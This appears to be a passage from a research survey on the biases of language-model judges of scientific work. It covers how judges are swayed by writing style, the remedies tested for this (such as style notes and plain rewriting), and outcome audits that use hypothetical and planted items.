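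The rebuilt answers repeat any errors in the judgments behind them. Claude Fable 5.1 reached 82% because it had wrongly judged the other 18% of the open questions to be studied, and the template stated those errors without hedging. Calling a studied question unstudied may matter more to a researcher. GPT-6 Luna appears to have made this error on about one in six studied questions, based on its accuracy figures in a related test, and a hedge might have prompted the researcher to look again. Zyskind also reports mixed results when other models read the corrected answers and gave advice.

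### Style warnings and plain rewriting

Ji and colleagues tried to make judges discount style. In the mildest version, they told the judge to consider the influence of style before scoring. In two other versions, they gave the judge the idea along with a note containing the kind of style, an estimate of how far it was from neutral, and instructions on what not to reward. A strong general model wrote the note in one version, and a small model trained for the purpose, which they call SciStyleExtractor, wrote it in the other.

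To train the extractor, they ran two copies of the same judge, one with a correct note about the style and the other with the extractor's note, and adjusted the extractor until both copies gave similar scores. The figures are averages for four general-purpose judges, and the 56% is calculated from the published results for each judge.

| What the judge received | Score change due to style | Recognised the stronger idea | Preferred a strong plain idea to a weak persuasive one |
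| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Idea alone | 0.566 | 50% | 55% |
| Instruction to consider style | 0.581 | 55% | 57% |
| Notes from a general model | 0.999 | 56% | 85% |
| Notes from the extractor | 0.501 | 76% | 90% |

The general model's notes made the small judge Qwen3.5-4B over-correct. With them, it preferred the strong plain idea every time, but its success at recognising the stronger idea in the other test fell from 80% to 50%. It seems to have started marking down ideas that looked dressed up. This gives the right answer when the dressed-up idea is the weaker one, but it would penalise a good idea whose author writes with enthusiasm.

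The extractor had the best average on all three measures, but the average on the first obscures differences between judges. Style affected the scores of the two weaker judges less than before, but it affected those of DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3.5-27B more, with the figure for Qwen3.5-27B rising from 0.28 to 0.51. It is also a little odd that notes about style helped so much with recognising substance. The extractor may have learned to spot the benchmark's own kinds of weakened idea, such as "hollow" ones that keep the persuasive wording but lose the support. That would help less with real submissions.

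Very low sensitivity to style can be a bad sign. OpenReviewer, a model tuned to write reviews, scored 0.078 on the first measure when Ji and colleagues gave it background papers from the idea's field. But it also did not score the stronger idea higher in any pair, which suggests that it was giving nearly everything the same mark.

These methods all leave the submission's text unchanged. A more direct remedy would be to have a separate model rewrite every submission in plain language before the judge sees it. Urban, Kmoníčková and Urban, in *AI is Misled by GenAI*, did something similar with creativity tests. They scored language models' answers as originally worded and again after rewording them to be less verbose while keeping the core ideas. This comparison measures how much the wording contributes to a score, but no study discussed here tests whether plain rewriting makes judges of research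 more accurate.

One test of plain rewriting would be to have a model rewrite the assertive and cautious versions of the same papers from the rhetoric experiment, then check whether the half-point gap between them closes. Rewriting would probably lose some content. Annotators who checked 40 of Ji and colleagues' plain versions found that 95% kept the substance of the idea, so perhaps one paper in twenty would lose some of it. Rewriting could also delete a true and useful statement that nobody had solved the problem before.

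### Two untested remedies

Asking for a prior probability addresses surprising claims more directly. The judge would first estimate how likely a claim is from the study's question and design, without seeing the results. It would then see the results and estimate how many times more likely they would be if the claim were true than if it were false. A program would multiply the prior odds by this ratio. If the judge consistently gave higher ratios to surprising claims than to unsurprising ones with equally strong evidence, that would show the bias.

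AutoDiscovery already does arithmetic of this kind to measure surprise, partly because GPT-4o abandoned its earlier estimate when it read mixed evidence. No study here tests the procedure on reviews of papers. The procedure would depend on decent priors, and a judge too sure of the textbook view would still underrate a correct challenge to it.

Giving soundness and significance separate boxes on one review form, as conferences do, doesn't keep judgments of truth and interest apart. In the rhetoric experiment under the strict prompt, when rewriting changed Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's overall rating, its soundness score tended to change with it (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63 for the two rewriting models), although the reported results were the same.

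Using two sessions would separate soundness from interest more firmly. One would rate soundness from the methods and results alone, and the other would rate interest assuming the results were true. Zyskind's work gives some reason to expect this to help, because models judged more clearly in a separate session than in the middle of general advice. But he separated a judgment from its explanation, and these studies did not test separating soundness from interest.

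### Checking the judge against outcomes

All the remedies so far compare a judge's verdicts with people's opinions or with its verdicts on another version of the same text. An outcome audit checks whether the work the judge favoured turned out better, by repeating the studies in finished papers or carrying out proposed ideas. The sample has to include rejected work, or the audit will miss true ideas that the judge wrongly rejected.

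A panel of other AI reviewers can't supply the outcomes. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), the 45-scientist study mentioned earlier, the AI reviewers' points overlapped far more than the human reviewers' did.

In a hypothetical audit, a judge has read 2,000 ideas and approved 200. Experts who can't see its verdicts sort the ideas into 600 surprising and 1,400 ordinary ones. Researchers then carry out 40 randomly chosen ideas from each of four groups, without knowing which the judge approved.

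| Group | Ideas | Carried out | Worked | Estimated total that would work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approved, surprising | 120 | 40 | 8 | 24 |
| Approved, ordinary | 80 | 40 | 28 | 56 |
| Rejected, surprising | 480 | 40 | 4 | 48 |
| Rejected, ordinary | 1,320 | 40 | 20 | 660 |

Among approved ideas, 20% of the surprising ones and 70% of the ordinary ones worked. An even-handed judge could produce this gap, since surprising ideas fail more often anyway. The rejected ideas show the bias, because 50% of the ordinary ideas the judge rejected worked, compared with 20% of the surprising ones it approved, a difference of 30 percentage points (95% interval roughly 10 to 50). Replacing the 120 approved surprising ideas with 120 random ordinary rejects would have produced about 60 successes instead of 24.

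The estimated totals also show how often the judge approved surprising and ordinary ideas of equal correctness. Among ideas that would work, it approved 24 of about 72 surprising ones (33%) and 56 of about 716 ordinary ones (8%). Among ideas that would fail, it approved 18% of the surprising ones and 4% of the ordinary ones. These rates are rough, because with four successes in a sample of 40, the 480 surprising rejects could contain anywhere from about 13 to 114 successes.

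Correctness alone doesn't measure value, because a surprising success may be worth more than an ordinary one. With these numbers, the judge's choice is better if one surprising success is worth more than 2.5 ordinary ones. An audit can't determine whether it is, but it can show the people running the system what trade-off they have been accepting.

Carrying out 160 ideas is expensive, so planted items are a useful supplement. The auditors mix into the queue 100 ordinary ideas they already know are correct, such as unpublished replications that succeeded. In separate sessions, they also give the judge the same 100 ideas in more assertive wording. Macharla Vasu and colleagues recommend this kind of paired test because they found that confident rewrites often changed whether a paper was accepted or rejected.

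Suppose the judge approves 8 of the plain versions and 19 of the assertive ones, with 12 ideas approved only in the assertive version and one only in the plain version. If wording made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur in about 1 in 300 audits. The 92 rejected plain versions also show how often the judge discards correct but ordinary work.

Planted flaws need to be subtle, because GPT-5.4 caught the glaring flaws that Ho and colleagues inserted but missed many real ones. Auditors should keep the planted items away from any system that trains on the judge's scores. They should also repeat the audit whenever the judge changes, because Guo found that strictness can differ greatly between versions of the same model.
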